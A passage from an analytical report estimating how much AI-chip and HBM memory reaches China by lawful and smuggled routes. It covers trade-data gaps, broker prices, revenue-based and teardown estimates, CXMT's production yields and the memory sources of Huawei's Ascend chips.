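A Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) article on trade between China and the United States discusses similar causes, including tariffs that change declared prices, disrupted shipping and factories moving abroad. It concludes that mirror data alone cannot separate them. It adds that trade through Hong Kong has traditionally made American import figures exceed China's reported exports.

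Freight and insurance cannot explain a sixfold difference, but sales through a third country could. A researcher could test this by checking whether Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore and Hong Kong are large enough to fill the gap. The researcher could also check the trade records for ordinary computers, which nobody needs to smuggle. If they show a similar gap, the server gap probably has an innocent explanation. Smuggling becomes much more likely if the gap is confined to servers at around $280,000 each and widened when the United States tightened its rules.

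Searching trade records for named chips finds far less. Besides the 50 shipments it traced through Asia, C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. These findings prove that chips arrived, but they give only a minimum, because the search misses contracts and customs forms that do not name the chip.

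### Prices, revenues and teardowns

A high price in China does not show how many chips got in. One broker arranged a sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, about twice what a server maker would have charged. That premium could exist whether 10,000 chips were smuggled in each year or 200,000.

Price changes are also ambiguous. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025. An analyst who looked only at the lower price might have concluded that smugglers were bringing in more chips.

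Company revenues can also be used to estimate the amount of smuggled memory. In an analysis of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI treats unusually high monthly sales at CoAsia and Faraday, the two Taiwanese firms in the Samsung case, as sales of smuggled HBM. It converts these sales to gigabytes at $15 each and assigns 80 per cent to Huawei. By this method, smuggled memory supplied about 150,000 Ascend 910Cs in 2025 and could supply 80,000 of the newer Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls this highly speculative.

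The weakest part of the estimate is the assumed price. If the distributor charged $30 a gigabyte because of the worldwide shortage, the same revenue would represent half as much memory. Adding the two companies' extra sales would count some of the same memory twice, because Faraday reportedly received its stacks from CoAsia.

Teardowns, in which engineers open finished chips, are the most reliable evidence of what those few chips contain. One teardown found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C, which established that Huawei had used foreign parts, but not in how many chips. If engineers bought ten 910Cs at random and found Korean memory in all of them, up to about 26 per cent of production could still contain Chinese memory, at 95 per cent confidence. Real samples are less informative because the chips may all come from one batch.

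### A ledger of China's memory

Estimates in H100-equivalents leave out loose HBM, which adds no computing capacity until someone builds it into an accelerator. Counting HBM stacks puts the routes in a common unit. The table's figures are rough calculations from published estimates and cover late 2024 to 2026, except where the table gives other dates.

| Source of HBM | Stacks | Quality of the figure |
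|---|---|---|
| Loose stacks bought before the control | 13 million | One research firm's estimate |
| Inside lawful H20s, to April 2025 | 8.8 million | Good, based on the value of imports |
| Inside licensed H200s, 2026 | 0.5 million, or 3.6 million if 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong | Disputed |
| Inside smuggled accelerators, 2024–2025 | 2.8 million (1.3 to 6.5 million) | Depends on the detection rate |
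| Loose stacks in decoy packages | Unknown | No reliable count |
| Chinese production, 2026 | 1 to 2 million | Forecasts |

The H20 figure is based on about 1.47 million chips with six 16-gigabyte stacks each. The row for smuggled accelerators multiplies the April study's 466,000 chips by an average of six stacks per chip, since H100s have five active stacks and B200s have eight. The H200 row assumes a price of $30,000 a chip. The table omits the A800s and H800s that China bought legally before October 2023.

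If Epoch AI's speculative figures for smuggled loose memory are right, about 1.5 million of these stacks will have ended up in working Huawei chips by the end of 2026. The number smuggled would be higher, because some stacks go to other companies and others break.

By these figures, about 22 million stacks reached China by apparently lawful routes and roughly 3 million inside smuggled accelerators. Decoy packages could reverse that order only if the trade in them were far larger than anyone has reported. The H20s alone brought in about as much memory bandwidth as the whole stockpile, because their stacks are faster.

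Stacks in different rows are not always interchangeable. Memory in an H20 is tied to that chip. The stockpile is mostly 16-gigabyte HBM2E, which fits the 910C but not the 950DT. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei entered 2026 with enough stockpiled memory for 280,000 910Cs, plus another 150,000 if smuggled memory had replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It expects Huawei to use up the remaining stockpile this year.

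### How much HBM CXMT can make

Forecasts of Chinese production often don't make clear whether a "unit" is a stack or one of the DRAM dies inside it. One forecast from early 2026, that CXMT would make 7 million units, enough for 600,000 accelerators, must mean stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator, 7 million stacks are enough for 875,000 packages, of which about 610,000 would work at the 70 per cent packaging success rate that AI Frontiers assumes. Seven million dies would make only 875,000 eight-layer stacks, enough for about 77,000 working accelerators at the same rate.

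Seven million stacks is still too many for 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a wafer to finishing an accelerator. If the increase is steady, accelerators finished in 2026 can use memory from about 110,000 wafers. At no more than 600 dies each, those wafers hold enough for about 8 million eight-layer stacks before any losses. CXMT would need a yield of nearly 85 per cent to get 7 million working stacks.

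CXMT's actual yield is much lower. In October, Reuters' sources put it at 20 to 30 per cent for HBM3E, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). Morgan Stanley has since estimated about 40 per cent and said that mass production began in November (장, 2026, *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%*). Nomura's estimate from the same week was about 25 per cent after final inspection. The banks' estimates may differ because they measure yield at different stages, since some stacks pass early tests but fail the last one.

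At a 25 per cent yield, the 110,000 wafers would give about 2 million stacks, the same as SemiAnalysis's forecast for the year. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis thought this enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, but each 910C needs eight stacks, so 2 million could supply at most 250,000. Seven million stacks would fit 2027 better, because SemiAnalysis expects 55,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, and the same arithmetic then gives about 7 million stacks at the same yield.

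Raising the yield from 25 to 40 per cent would increase output by 60 per cent without new machines. Chinese industry sources expect yields of 50 to 70 per cent by the second quarter of 2027. That would be fast, though 장 cites reports that Samsung and SK Hynix began HBM3E production at 10 to 20 per cent in 2024. CXMT's 17.1 billion yuan packaging plant in Shanghai has been delayed from mid-2026 to the end of the year.

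Even CXMT's working HBM3E stacks may not perform at the level of HBM3E. Reuters' sources said that they came closer in tests to SK Hynix's HBM3, so an estimate that counts each as one HBM3E stack would overstate China's supply. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes production in small quantities, and Alibaba's chip unit and the Chinese designer Cambricon were testing the product in September.

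### Huawei's own memory

Huawei sells two versions of its Ascend 950 with its own brand of memory, but it might not make the DRAM itself. Epoch AI thinks CXMT could supply the DRAM for both.

The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, half the bandwidth of the 910C. A purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor dies to be HBM, so it is probably more like the low-power DRAM in phones. Huawei aims this version at processing prompts, where slow memory matters less. The 950DT has the same processor but is meant for generating answers, and its 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second require HBM.

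Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number of chips | HBM stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0 |
| 910C | Mostly the foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 3.4 million |
| 950DT | CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC | 240,000 | 1.0 million |
| 950DT | Smuggled | 80,000 | 0.3 million |

The last column is again multiplication, with eight stacks in a 910C and four in a 950DT. By this estimate, foreign memory makes up about 80 per cent of the HBM in Huawei's 2026 chips, even though two-thirds of the chips could run on Chinese memory of some kind. A headline that Huawei mostly uses domestic memory could therefore be accurate if it counts chips but not if it counts HBM.

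Huawei has reportedly asked some of its customers to find their own memory stacks. Any estimate of smuggled memory based on the sales of two Taiwanese companies would not include stacks bought that way.

The 950PR makes it harder to infer leakage from Huawei's output. An analyst who saw 1.5 million Ascends and assumed each had eight HBM stacks would estimate 12 million stacks in total, when the actual number is probably under 5 million. The 7 million difference would look like evidence of large-scale smuggling.
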